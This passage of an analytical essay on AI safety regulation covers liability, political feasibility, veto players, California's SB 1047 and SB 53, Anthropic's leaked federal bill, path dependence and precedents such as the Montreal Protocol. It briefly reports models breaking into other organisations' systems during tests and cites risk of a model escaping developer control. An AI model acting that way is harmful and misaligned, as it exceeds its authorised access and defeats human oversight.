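Sacks would rely on product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he told the leading companies to slow down on their own if they wanted to, without an antitrust exemption or an approval process that replaced liability. From 9 December 2026, the EU will apply strict liability to standalone software, so victims will not have to prove that the maker was careless. An advantage of liability is that no official has to predict which models are dangerous. But it works poorly for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns and a court can award damages only after the harm has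 happened. The EU uses liability alongside the AI Act, and the United States could also combine it with other rules.

Fear of regulatory capture can even support stronger regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but does not want the company winning the race to design the rules. Light rules do not protect against this. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the Accord lets companies define the scope of their own oversight. Legislators who take Sacks's charge seriously could exempt small firms from the expensive duties and have standards for large firms set by a body that the large firms neither fund nor staff.

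## Whose acceptance makes a reform feasible

Large AI companies would probably resist a standards body that they could neither fund nor staff. A gradualist might call such a body infeasible for that reason, while an advocate of replacement would answer that Congress can create it without their consent. The two are using "feasible" differently. The word can mean that people could carry out a reform, that they would succeed if they tried, or that they are willing to do it now.

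### Three meanings of "feasible"

In *Political Feasibility*, the philosophers Gilabert and Lawford-Smith call a state of affairs feasible, roughly, if people could bring it about. On their account, hard constraints, such as the laws of logic and physics, rule an outcome out, while soft constraints, such as a lack of money or a hostile political culture, only make it less likely, and people can often change them. If no hard constraint stands in the way, feasibility is a matter of degree and depends on how likely particular people are to succeed under the soft constraints they face.

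A law could require an outside audit before a developer releases a frontier model. If the auditor had to prove that the model would never cause a catastrophe, the law might well hit a hard limit, since nobody can test a model on every input it could receive. An audit that checks whether the developer ran certain tests and reported the results honestly faces only soft limits. These are a shortage of qualified auditors and a lack of common standards, and a legislature can reduce both with money and time.

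Brennan and Southwood (2007), in *Feasibility in Action and Attitude*, define feasibility as a reasonable probability of success, given that the person tries. By this definition, it isn't feasible for a person without medical training to perform a delicate brain operation. No law of nature prevents it, but the attempt would almost certainly fail. A father who is too lazy to get out of bed for his daughter's hockey game will almost certainly miss it, but going is still feasible because he would get there if he tried.

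The philosopher David Estlund similarly argues that being unwilling to do something doesn't make a person unable to do it. A lecturer can dance like a chicken in front of the class, even if it is certain that he won't.

By this test, an outside audit is probably feasible for the largest developers, since six of them have agreed under the White House Accord to hire external auditors by the end of 2026. Auditing every model before release would take longer and cost more, but a company's refusal to allow such audits is evidence only of what that company will do.

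A reform can therefore be highly feasible but unlikely to happen. Suppose Congress has a 10 percent chance of seriously trying to pass an audit law, and a 90 percent chance of succeeding if it tries. The law is highly feasible for Congress but has only a 9 percent chance of passing. The 9 percent figure is the one a company needs when planning its budget, while a voter deciding whether to blame Congress needs the 90 percent figure. A campaigner needs to know how much a campaign would change the odds. If it doubled the chance that Congress tries, the chance of a law would rise from 9 to 18 percent.

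Whether a reform is feasible also depends on who is trying to achieve it. Brennan and Southwood warn that people often say "we ought to" when they mean some other group. In September 2026, one objection stopped Senator Warner's attempt to pass his testing bill. Passing it was feasible for the Senate, which would have succeeded if enough members had tried, but not for Warner alone.

A weakness of the test, as Wiens points out in *Analyzing Feasibility Constraints*, is that it ignores whatever stops people from trying. Southwood and Gilabert (2016) discuss the related problem of people who cannot bring themselves to act. Someone terrified of spiders might easily pick one up if he tried, but be unable to make himself try.

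Competition may put AI developers in a milder version of this position. A chief executive who held back a model for a three-month audit while rivals released theirs might lose customers, and perhaps the job. A law that bound every developer would remove much of this risk, so a company's reluctance to act alone is weak evidence that it could not accept a common rule.

People can also make a reform infeasible by their own choices. In an example that Brennan and Southwood take from the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Adams promises to meet Brown at six, but at five he goes to a cinema 65 minutes away. Brennan and Southwood think that what Adams ought to do depends on what he can still do, but that how others should regard him depends on it much less. A developer that kept no usable test records might be right that nobody could audit its model by next month. Legislators could give it a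 later deadline and still penalise it for the missing records.

### Whose agreement a law needs

The political scientist George Tsebelis uses the term veto player for a person or body whose agreement is needed to change a policy. An ordinary federal law in the United States needs the House, the Senate and the president, unless two-thirds of each chamber override a presidential veto. Adding a veto player makes change harder only if the new player would reject something the others would all accept.

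In gradual reform, an acceptable first step can remove the support for a larger one. Suppose laws are rated from 0 to 10 by how much protection they provide, and present law is rated 2. The president prefers a 4 and judges every bill by how close it comes to that, so he will sign anything between 2 and 6. A Congress that wants strict rules can get almost 6 in a single bill. If it first passes a modest bill at 4, the president has exactly what he wants and will veto any further increase.

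Gradualists would answer that preferences change, and a president who has seen the rule work may come to want 6. The result also depends on the starting point. If AI progress reduced the protection present law provides from 2 to 0, the same president would sign anything up to 8, even though his ideal had not changed.

Companies have no vote on reforms, but their refusal matters if they can persuade a veto player or if enforcement depends on their help. The public has no veto either, and acts mainly through elections. A poll showing that nearly everyone wants guardrails doesn't show which ones people would defend once they had to accept the drawbacks.

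A rule can fail because the agency that must carry it out lacks staff or money, even if the agency does not oppose it. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis of California's bill, reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to need eight people and about $2 million a year. The department said it could implement the bill only with extra funding. An audit law would need far more specialised staff, so it could fail for lack of auditors even if every veto player accepted it.

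### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's two AI safety bills, SB 1047 and SB 53, are useful to compare because state senator Scott Wiener wrote both and Governor Gavin Newsom decided on both. The legislature passed SB 1047 with broad support in 2024 (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*). Technology groups fought it, and Nancy Pelosi and other federal politicians from California shared their concerns. Newsom vetoed it that September, writing that a law aimed only at the most advanced models could give people "a false sense of security".

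In Brennan and Southwood's sense, enacting SB 1047 was feasible for Newsom, who only had to sign it, but not for Wiener, who tried hard and failed.

Newsom then convened a group of experts, co-led by Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* found that the group's recommendations mostly mirrored the policies Newsom had just vetoed, except that they included no serious discussion of legal liability. Wiener revised SB 53 to follow the group's report.

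| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety protocol | Yes, before training | Yes, and the developer must publish it |
| Liability for catastrophic harm | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable catastrophic risk | Yes | No |
| Outside audits | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
| New oversight body | Board of Frontier Models | No; reports go to an existing office |
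| Plan for a public computing cluster | Yes | Yes |

Legislators kept cutting SB 53's requirements until late in the process. An earlier version required audits from 2030, but they removed this shortly before the final votes. They also raised the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million. Transformer observed that without audits, the state would depend almost entirely on insiders to learn that a company had broken its own promises.

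The Senate had approved an earlier version of the bill by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025, and the Assembly passed the amended bill by 45 to 7 in September. But the legislature had also passed SB 1047, so Wiener's main difficulty was winning over Governor Newsom, whose change of mind mattered most.

The companies' positions changed less. Anthropic went from cautious support for an amended SB 1047 to endorsing SB 53. In August, OpenAI had asked Newsom to let developers meet California's requirements by signing the EU's Code or an agreement with a federal agency. After he signed SB 53, OpenAI welcomed the prospect of harmonising the law with federal rules, and Meta called the law "a positive step". However, trade groups whose members include some of these companies had urged Newsom to veto the bill. The official list of opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and seven other business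 groups, but no frontier developer.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave his account of both bills in a December 2026 post, which appears in Chinese in 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026). In 2024, he concluded that SB 1047 would almost certainly fail unless at least one large AI company was at least neutral, and that all of them detested it. Anthropic, with about 500 employees, was not yet large. He spent weeks on the bill, drafting alternative structures and trying to get other companies to soften their opposition, but they decided that even the amended version was too strict. He writes that SB 53's sponsors had to compromise until at least one large company besides Anthropic became neutral.

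If Amodei is right, the large companies together had something close to a veto, but any one of them could lift it by staying neutral. Reform therefore didn't require the whole industry to agree, or even one large company to support it.

Amodei's account deserves some caution because he took part in the negotiations and was defending his company's strategy against safety advocates, whom he partly blames for provoking a lasting coalition against regulation. Wiener also changed many things at once, and by 2025 Newsom had a report from experts he had chosen himself, so we cannot tell from two bills which change was decisive. But SB 53, like the bill Newsom vetoed, covers only the most advanced models, so the fault he named in his veto probably wasn't what stopped him.

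Events in Europe suggest that the need for a neutral company is specific to California politics. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code, but the AI Act still applies to it.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

By 2026 Anthropic was one of the largest AI companies and was proposing its own laws. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June essay, that transparency laws and similar measures had until then "felt like all that was possible". Anthropic now supported mandatory testing, audits and giving the government power to block dangerous models. It drafted a bill based on this proposal and shared it with some congressional offices. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October.

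Anthropic's leaked draft bill would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. The risk would also have to reach California's thresholds for catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage). According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Independent evaluators, whom the developer could pay, would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

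Safety advocates reacted angrily to Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. The FRONTIER Act would set standards for evaluators, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Under Anthropic's draft, the court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking a model might do to its developer and users. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft did not require the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model in use. Hashim did think the draft's provisions on security and automated AI research were better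 than the FRONTIER Act's.

Encode had co-sponsored SB 53, which contains the same thresholds, but accepting them there did not mean accepting them in Anthropic's draft. In California they mainly determine which risks a company has to assess and report, while in the draft they would determine when the government could act. Leaving small risks out of a report does limited harm, but applying the same thresholds to a blocking power could force officials to wait. The break-in at Hugging Face killed nobody, so the department would have had to persuade a judge that something far worse was imminent.

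Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied within days. He compared the court procedure to existing law on urgent workplace dangers and said the draft would not replace export controls or other national security powers. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, quotes Cimino's statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and answers that some AI mistakes are irreversible, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards.

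Amodei's December post defends the use of courts on different grounds. He thinks an agency with unlimited power to block models may become lenient because nobody forces it to be rigorous, while one that has to justify its decisions to a judge will prepare them carefully. This is possible, but the American drug regulator can refuse a new medicine without going to court first, and companies more often accuse it of being too strict than too lenient.

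The company retreated furthest on state laws. In June it had asked Congress not to override state rules without passing a "rigorous" federal law (Sunil, 2026, *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*). After the leak, Cimino conceded that the draft's wording on preemption was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. In December Amodei called the wording too broad, admitted that he had not read the text, and said federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed.

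Cimino had also said that the draft overrode state laws because some members of Congress had "deep reservations" about any bill that did not constrain regulation at some level. Preemption was meant to win their votes, but it lost votes on the other side. LawAI recounts that Obernolte, a Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state laws before he persuaded Trahan.

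The November elections changed that bargain. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* when discussing Amodei's new position. Most Democrats have less reason than Republicans to trade away state laws. It is hard to know whether Anthropic changed its position because of the election, the criticism or its own second thoughts. The new position alone doesn't make a strong federal law feasible. A bill that leaves states free to go further may lose the Republican senators whom preemption was meant to attract, and it would still need some of their votes.

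### The willingness Aristotle's rule requires

Aristotle wrote of changes that people "will be both willing and able to adopt". He had little need to say which people he meant, because the citizens who adopted a Greek city's constitution also held its offices and obeyed its laws. In AI regulation, by contrast, legislators and a president or governor adopt the law, officials and auditors apply it, and a few companies have to obey it.

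The rule is most plausible if each condition applies to the group whose role requires it. Veto players have to be willing, because no law can pass without them. Officials and auditors have to be able, meaning that they would probably succeed if they tried. Companies have to be able to comply and, where officials depend on their help, willing to give it. Aristotle's "will be" also allows for persuasion, so a reformer may propose something that a governor rejects today if there is a realistic way to change the governor's mind.

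Under the rule, a reform can be feasible even if the companies it regulates oppose it, though people often take the rule to require their prior agreement. SB 53 became law even though much of organised industry asked Newsom to veto it. Companies' positions can also change quickly, and a plan built around Anthropic's view of state laws in October would have been out of date by December. Developers' objections can still be good evidence about costs, or about which politicians the developers are likely to sway. But anyone who calls an audit law infeasible because developers dislike it still has to identify the veto player the developers would persuade, or the part of the audit that nobody could carry out without them.

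## How early rules become hard to change, and how they change anyway

A governor or legislature that would have accepted a strict rule at the start may reject it ten years later, because companies and officials have by then adapted to a weaker one. In the more useful version of the theory of path dependence, each step makes the next step in the same direction more attractive compared with the alternatives, an effect economists call increasing returns. This is more specific than the idea that "history matters", which is how people often describe path dependence and is true of almost everything. Economists developed the theory to explain competition between technologies, and political scientists later applied it to laws.

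### Arthur's two technologies

In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur modeled people choosing, one after another, between two technologies that both improve with use. In one version of the model, everyone has the same preferences, nobody owns either technology, and each person's payoff depends only on how many people have already adopted the technology they choose.

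| Previous adopters of that technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff from A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| Payoff from B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 19 | 22 | 25 | 28 | 31 |

The first adopter compares 10 with 4 and picks A. The next does the same, since B still has no users and is still worth 4. After 30 people have chosen A, it is worth 13 to the next person, while B is still worth 4. Each person makes the best choice available at the time, so everyone chooses A, although B improves three times as fast and would have overtaken A after 30 adoptions. If ten people adopt at each level in the table, 100 adopters get a total of 1,450 from A, but they would have got 1,750 from B.

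Arthur's two technologies could be two designs for an AI safety law. Suppose 100 countries and American states each pass one law. Under design A, developers publish their own frameworks and must follow them. Under design B, the state sets the standards and sends inspectors. Design A works tolerably from the first day because developers already have frameworks. The first government to try design B has no proven standards and hardly any qualified inspectors, but each government that adopts it trains more people and publishes more test results, which helps the next. With the payoffs in Arthur's example, every legislature would sensibly choose A, and the later ones would be worse off than if the earlier ones had chosen B.

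By the same figures, the chance to change course can pass quickly. After ten jurisdictions have adopted A, the other 90 would still gain by all adopting B, with a combined total of 1,440 instead of 1,350. After 20 have adopted A, the other 80 would lose by doing so, with a combined total of 1,160 instead of 1,240. The chance would last longer if more jurisdictions were still to come.

Chance can also decide the outcome. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) describes a market where half the adopters prefer technology A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. At first each adopter picks their favourite, so A's lead rises and falls at random. Eventually one technology gets so far ahead that even people who prefer the other do better by joining the majority. An observer who knows everyone's preferences can predict that one technology will take the whole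 market, but not which one. In AI policy, New York's governor signed her state's law three months after California's was signed, and had it redrafted to match. If she had signed first, California might have had to adjust instead.

### Why politics may be harder to reverse than markets

The political scientist Paul Pierson (2000) argues in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that increasing returns are at least as common in politics as in markets, and often harder to escape. He gives four reasons.

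Political results usually depend on many people acting together. Everyone benefits from a safer AI industry whether or not they campaigned for it, so many people leave the campaigning to others, and potential campaigners first want to know whether enough others will join. Groups that have already organised therefore have a large advantage, and some last a long time. Pierson cites Theda Skocpol's research on the largest American voluntary associations, which found that ten of the 40 founded before 1900 still had more than 1 percent of the population as members a century or more later.

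Politics also involves many binding institutions, such as laws. A law applies even to people who object to it, whereas someone who dislikes an employer can look for another job. People acquire skills and build relationships that suit the existing law, so they have more to lose if it changes.

A third reason early rules are hard to change is that people in authority can use their power to rewrite them in their own favour, so a small initial advantage may grow. In time their opponents may stop trying to change the rules, leaving no visible conflict to show that anyone wanted something different.

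The results of political decisions are hard to judge. A company with a bad product soon sees its sales fall, but a safety regulator has no comparable figure. Even when people know something has gone wrong, they may not know which rule caused it, and they tend to notice evidence that fits what they already believe.

Competition and learning can move markets off a bad path, but Pierson thinks both are weaker in politics. A failing regulator has no rival agency ready to take over its work. Politicians also tend to think about the next election, and most political institutions make existing rules easier to keep than to replace.

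In an AI safety regime, four mechanisms are likely to make a rule harder to replace:

1. **Sunk compliance costs.** A developer that has built its tests and reporting procedures around one law must pay again to comply with a different one. It cannot recover the money it has spent, but the old procedures remain useful only as long as the old law does.
2. **Trained staff.** Officials improve at whatever the present rule has them do. California's Office of Emergency Services will gain experience in handling incident reports, but none in testing models.
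3. **Beneficiaries.** The auditors that companies hire under the White House Accord will have a business to protect. Large developers may also defend a system that lets them choose their auditors.
4. **Shared expectations.** Drafters reuse wording that companies and courts already know. Anthropic's draft federal bill, for example, reused California's thresholds for catastrophic risk.

These mechanisms work mainly against a change in the kind of rule, such as letting a public body decide how much risk is acceptable. They don't always work against stronger rules of the same kind. An auditor will welcome a law that requires more audits, and an office that already receives incident reports can easily handle more detailed ones. Pierson quotes the political scientist Margaret Levi, who compares path dependence to climbing a tree. A climber can move to another branch, but tends to follow the one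 she started on. Starting from accepted arrangements is a good plan if reformers want stronger rules of the same kind.

### When a lasting rule is simply a good one

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think people are too quick to see lock-in. Their paper *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* separates three degrees of path dependence, which the table below illustrates with invented examples from AI law.

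| Degree | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice lasts but does no harm. | A law gives companies 15 days to report an incident, and 14 would have worked equally well. |
| Second | An early choice turns out worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this at the time. | A law covers models above a certain amount of training computation, and a later discovery makes that a poor guide to danger. |
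| Third | People know, or could have known, of a better and affordable alternative, but do not adopt it. | Legislators keep that threshold after everyone knows it no longer works and a cheap replacement is available. |

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the first two degrees are common. They regard only the third as a real market failure, and they think it is rare because someone can usually make money by correcting it. In Arthur's example, an owner of technology B could pay the first ten adopters 6 each and the next ten 3 each. This would make B as attractive as A for about 90 in total, which the owner could recover from later users. If the owner waited until 50 people had adopted A, winning over new adopters would cost about 260. This fits Arthur's warning that a small subsidy does nothing for a technology that has already been shut out.

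Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the standard examples. Sony's Betamax had the American market for home video recorders almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS machines were outselling it within months of their arrival. They attribute this to VHS's longer recording times. The other famous example is the QWERTY keyboard, which is supposed to have kept out the faster Dvorak layout. Puffert, in *Path Dependence*, reports that Liebowitz and Margolis found the evidence for Dvorak dubious and put its advantage at 6 percent at most. But he adds that they never answered the historical argument that QWERTY won because early typing schools happened to teach it.

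Their remedy works much less well for laws. As Pierson points out, nobody can patent an institution or raise venture capital to build one, so nobody can own a regulatory design and profit by paying governments to try it. A national government could do something similar by giving grants to the first states that adopt a stricter system, but the grants would face the same political obstacles. Puffert replies that in the cases that interest most researchers, people committed to one option before anyone could know which was better. This seems the most likely danger in AI policy, where legislators are choosing rules for models that do not exist yet.

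Reformers still have good reason to ask whether a better rule is available now, and whether its benefits would outweigh the burdens of switching. New inspectors, retraining and a period of legal uncertainty are real burdens on society, so they belong in that comparison. But if reformers also count a senator's veto as a burden, every law that survives is efficient by definition, and they can never use the test to identify a bad one.

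Several kinds of evidence could distinguish lock-in from a good rule that has lasted. The most direct is a specific alternative that works better elsewhere, even after allowing for the money and effort needed to switch. Newcomers' choices are also evidence, provided they are free to choose. George Stephenson took the standard railway gauge from coal tramways near Newcastle, and Puffert explains that later railways copied it to connect with their neighbours, even when their engineers preferred another width. Their copying was therefore no evidence that the gauge was the best one. Lock-in is also more likely if people defend a rule only by pointing to the trouble of changing it, and never by its merits.

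An early rule also cannot have caused opposition that existed before it. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 when California had no law on frontier models, so an earlier weak law cannot be the reason SB 53 is weak. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year. Present AI rules may well become locked in, but so far resistance to stronger ones has mostly had other causes.

### What early internet security can teach

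*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by the expert group that Newsom set up after the veto, uses the internet's history to argue that early choices in AI policy will be hard to reverse. The report describes how the internet's designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another. Researchers were already calling for better computer security in the 1970s. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It spread out of his control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of them within a day.

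A court convicted Morris under a computer crime law, but the weaknesses he had exposed remained. Over the next decade the network passed from the Defense Department to commercial use, and many more companies and government bodies gained a stake in how it worked. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that by 2002 the flaws "had effectively become locked in". They infer that governments should assess risks before harm occurs, build safety into early designs, and act on AI while they still can.

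They also acknowledge that AI differs from the internet, because developers can test models in isolation and have more control over their release than the internet's designers had. Testing in isolation has looked less reassuring since the summer of 2026, when models broke into other organisations' systems during tests.

The case is good but incomplete evidence of lock-in. People knew about the danger early, which points towards Liebowitz and Margolis's third degree of path dependence. But it is unclear whether a more secure network was affordable at the time or would have grown as fast. Engineers have also improved security a great deal by adding encryption on top of the old protocols, so the original design did not rule out later repairs.

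Path dependence is harder to argue for laws than for technical designs. Internet protocols last largely because a computer that uses a different protocol cannot reach the others, so everyone has to switch together. A legislature can require this. Arthur's own example of a choice that individuals cannot reverse is which side of the road people drive on, but Sweden moved all its traffic from the left to the right on one day in 1967. California can likewise amend SB 53 without waiting for any other state.

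Laws persist mostly for political reasons, such as vetoes and the influence of people who benefit from them. The internet case shows that the number of people with a stake in a system can grow very quickly, which probably applies to AI law too. But the case is more relevant to technical choices in AI, such as the protocols that connect AI agents to other software. The history of other laws, such as those on medical devices and chemicals, is better evidence for claims about laws.

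### Four kinds of gradual change

Rules that nobody can abolish may still change a great deal. *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (Mahoney and Thelen, 2012) begins with Britain's House of Lords. The Labour Party, founded in 1900, wanted to eliminate this chamber of hereditary aristocrats, but more than a century later the chamber still exists. Governments of different parties instead transformed it gradually by restricting its powers in 1911, adding members appointed for life in 1958, and eventually removing most of the hereditary peers.

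Mahoney and Thelen, building on work by Thelen and Wolfgang Streeck, divide such changes into four types, and AI policy already has an example of each.

*Layering* means adding new rules to old ones, as SB 53 did with companies' frameworks. It can weaken an existing arrangement as well as strengthen it. Mahoney and Thelen describe how European conservatives who could not dismantle public pensions added voluntary private ones alongside them, hoping the balance would shift toward the private ones over time.

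*Drift* occurs when a rule's effect changes while its text stays the same. More efficient algorithms are already causing drift in thresholds based on training computation. Bommasani and colleagues observed that by June 2025 developers were also getting much of their progress from extra computation when a model is in use, which a training threshold does not count. Their report recommended that governments be able to replace the measure as well as adjust the number.

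Drift can also happen inside a company. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares AI developers with NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had recorded damage to the shuttle's booster seals over several flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. An AI company could similarly run every test its framework requires while its staff grow used to worrying results. Barkett and colleagues picked three famous disasters, so their cases cannot show how often this ends badly, but they give good reason to doubt that a rule still works just because the required tests were completed.

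*Conversion* uses an existing rule for a new purpose, as when the US government used export controls in June 2026 as something close to a licensing system for Anthropic's models.

*Displacement* replaces old rules with new ones. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump rescinded it on his first day back in office in January 2025, and within days signed an order that emphasized removing barriers to AI development instead. Displacement can produce a weaker regime as easily as the stronger one its advocates usually want.

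Mahoney and Thelen adapt a scheme by the political scientist Jacob Hacker to try to predict which type of change will occur. They ask how easily a rule's defenders can block change and how much room officials have to interpret or enforce the rule differently.

| | Little room for interpretation | Much room for interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong vetoes** | Layering | Drift |
| **Weak vetoes** | Displacement | Conversion |

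Defenders of an existing rule who hold strong vetoes can protect its text, but they often cannot stop others from adding to it or make anyone keep it up to date. If the defenders' vetoes are weak, reformers can replace a precise rule outright, and if the rule is vague, they have the easier option of reinterpreting it.

The scheme fits the two presidential examples well, because a president can rescind an executive order alone and export control law gives officials wide discretion. It doesn't fit the computation thresholds well. They leave almost no room for interpretation, so the table predicts layering, but they are drifting because no official may adjust a fixed number. Vetoes also differ between institutions within the same country. In little more than eighteen months, a US president displaced one rule by order and his officials converted another, while Congress passed no law on frontier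 safety. The scheme is therefore more useful for analysing a particular rule than a whole political system.

The theory predicts that reformers of a federal law, where vetoes are strong, will mostly have to add to what exists. That favours gradualists, and gradual reform can still produce strong results. In 1964 Congress created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as part of the Civil Rights Act, but gave it very limited powers to get the law passed. The commission's officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and the courts read the law broadly. According to research by Robert Lieberman that Mahoney and Thelen describe, the United States ended up with one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world. Opponents in Congress had weakened the text, but they had much less control over how officials and judges used it.

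New York's AI law is better placed than California's to grow in this way, because its new office can make rules. Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties, which leaves outside groups few ways to influence the law. But discretion can also weaken a law. Enforcement of American workplace safety rules has varied widely between administrations, and a future head of New York's office could use its rulemaking power to require very little of developers.

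## Weak first laws that were strengthened and weak first laws that lasted

Officials and judges built strong rules against job discrimination on a weak American statute, but other weak laws have stayed weak for decades. Of four other laws from outside AI, the treaty that protects the ozone layer and American drug law became much stricter. The American laws on medical devices and industrial chemicals, both passed in 1976, kept their main weaknesses for forty years or more. For each law, the question is whether the modest start made a stronger regime easier or harder to reach.

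### The Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the standard coolants in refrigerators and a common ingredient of spray cans and foams. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Governments signed a first treaty in Vienna in 1985, but it committed them only to research and cooperation. They agreed on cuts in the Montreal Protocol of 16 September 1987.

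Those cuts were modest. Industrial countries had to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it to 80 percent of that level from mid-1993 and 50 percent from mid-1998. They also had to freeze their use of halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Developing countries that used little of either had ten more years to comply. Some CFCs stay in the atmosphere for about a century, so halving consumption would have slowed the build-up of chlorine without stopping it.

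Governments tightened the schedule twice within about five years, in London in June 1990 and in Copenhagen in November 1992. The table gives the CFC consumption each version allowed an industrial country at the start of the year, as a share of its 1986 level. It leaves out small exemptions for essential uses.

| Year | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
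| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0% |
| 2000 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

They could move this fast because the Protocol has two procedures for change. An amendment, which governments need for adding a new chemical, binds only the countries that ratify it. An adjustment changes the schedule for a chemical the treaty already covers, and it binds every party without new ratification. It works as follows:

1. Expert panels review the science, the technology and the costs at least every four years.
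2. A government proposes a new schedule, and the treaty's secretariat circulates it at least six months before a meeting.
3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can vote. Under the 1987 text, a proposal needed two-thirds of the parties voting, and those parties had to account for at least half of total consumption.
4. The new schedule takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice of it, unless they choose another date.

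The London meeting used both procedures. Its adjustment replaced the halving of CFCs with a full phase-out and took effect in March 1991. Its amendment, which added more chemicals and a fund to help developing countries, took effect in August 1992, and only for the countries that had ratified it by then. The parties have always made adjustments by consensus, but the possibility of a vote probably discourages a lone government from holding out.

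A procedure for tightening only helps if governments want to use it, and after 1987 they did, partly because the science had become clearer. In 1985 British researchers had reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, but its cause was still in dispute when governments met in Montreal. In March 1988 an international panel organised by NASA concluded that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were largely responsible for the Antarctic loss.

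The interests of DuPont, the largest producer, had changed too. Early that month it told a group of senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Three weeks later, after the panel's report, it announced that it would stop making CFCs. DuPont was developing substitutes that cost more than CFCs and would sell badly as long as CFCs remained legal, so phasing out CFCs would create a market for them. Smaller companies without substitutes had less to gain from a phase-out.

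The modest treaty probably made the strict one easier to reach. Once CFC users knew that supply would shrink, they had a reason to look for alternatives, and some electronics firms found that they could clean circuit boards without CFCs at little or no extra cost. By 1990 negotiators had better evidence that a phase-out was affordable, which is how gradualists expect small steps to work. The scientific findings would have put pressure on governments even without the first treaty, but governments would then have had to negotiate and ratify the cuts from scratch.

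The early cuts also had a side effect, because many of the substitutes are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments needed another amendment, agreed in Kigali in 2016, to reduce the most important group of them. This one needed national ratification, and the United States did not ratify it until 2022.

### American drug law

The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 mainly required sellers to be honest about what they sold. It banned adulterated or misbranded drugs from interstate trade and required labels to disclose certain ingredients, including alcohol, opium and cocaine. Companies did not have to test drugs before selling them. In 1911 the Supreme Court decided that the ban on misbranding did not cover false claims that a drug could cure a disease. Congress banned such claims the next year, but prosecutors had to prove that the seller intended to defraud.

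Reformers introduced a stronger bill in 1933, and it spent five years in Congress. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), its drafts included no review of drugs before sale until just before it became law. The provision was a response to a disaster in 1937, when the S. E. Massengill Company dissolved sulfanilamide, an effective drug against infections, in diethylene glycol, a poison related to antifreeze. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and more than 100 people died. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could act against the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol.

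Under the 1938 Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the maker of a new drug had to send the FDA evidence that the drug was safe and then wait 60 days. If the agency did not object in that time, the company could start selling the drug without explicit approval.

This rule had its most important test in September 1960, when the company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, the FDA medical officer reviewing the application, found the evidence of safety inadequate. She repeatedly declared the application incomplete, and each time the company had to resubmit it, which restarted the waiting period. By the time the German manufacturer withdrew the drug in November 1961, it had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. The United States had few cases, many of them from samples that the company had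 given to doctors in a supposed trial.

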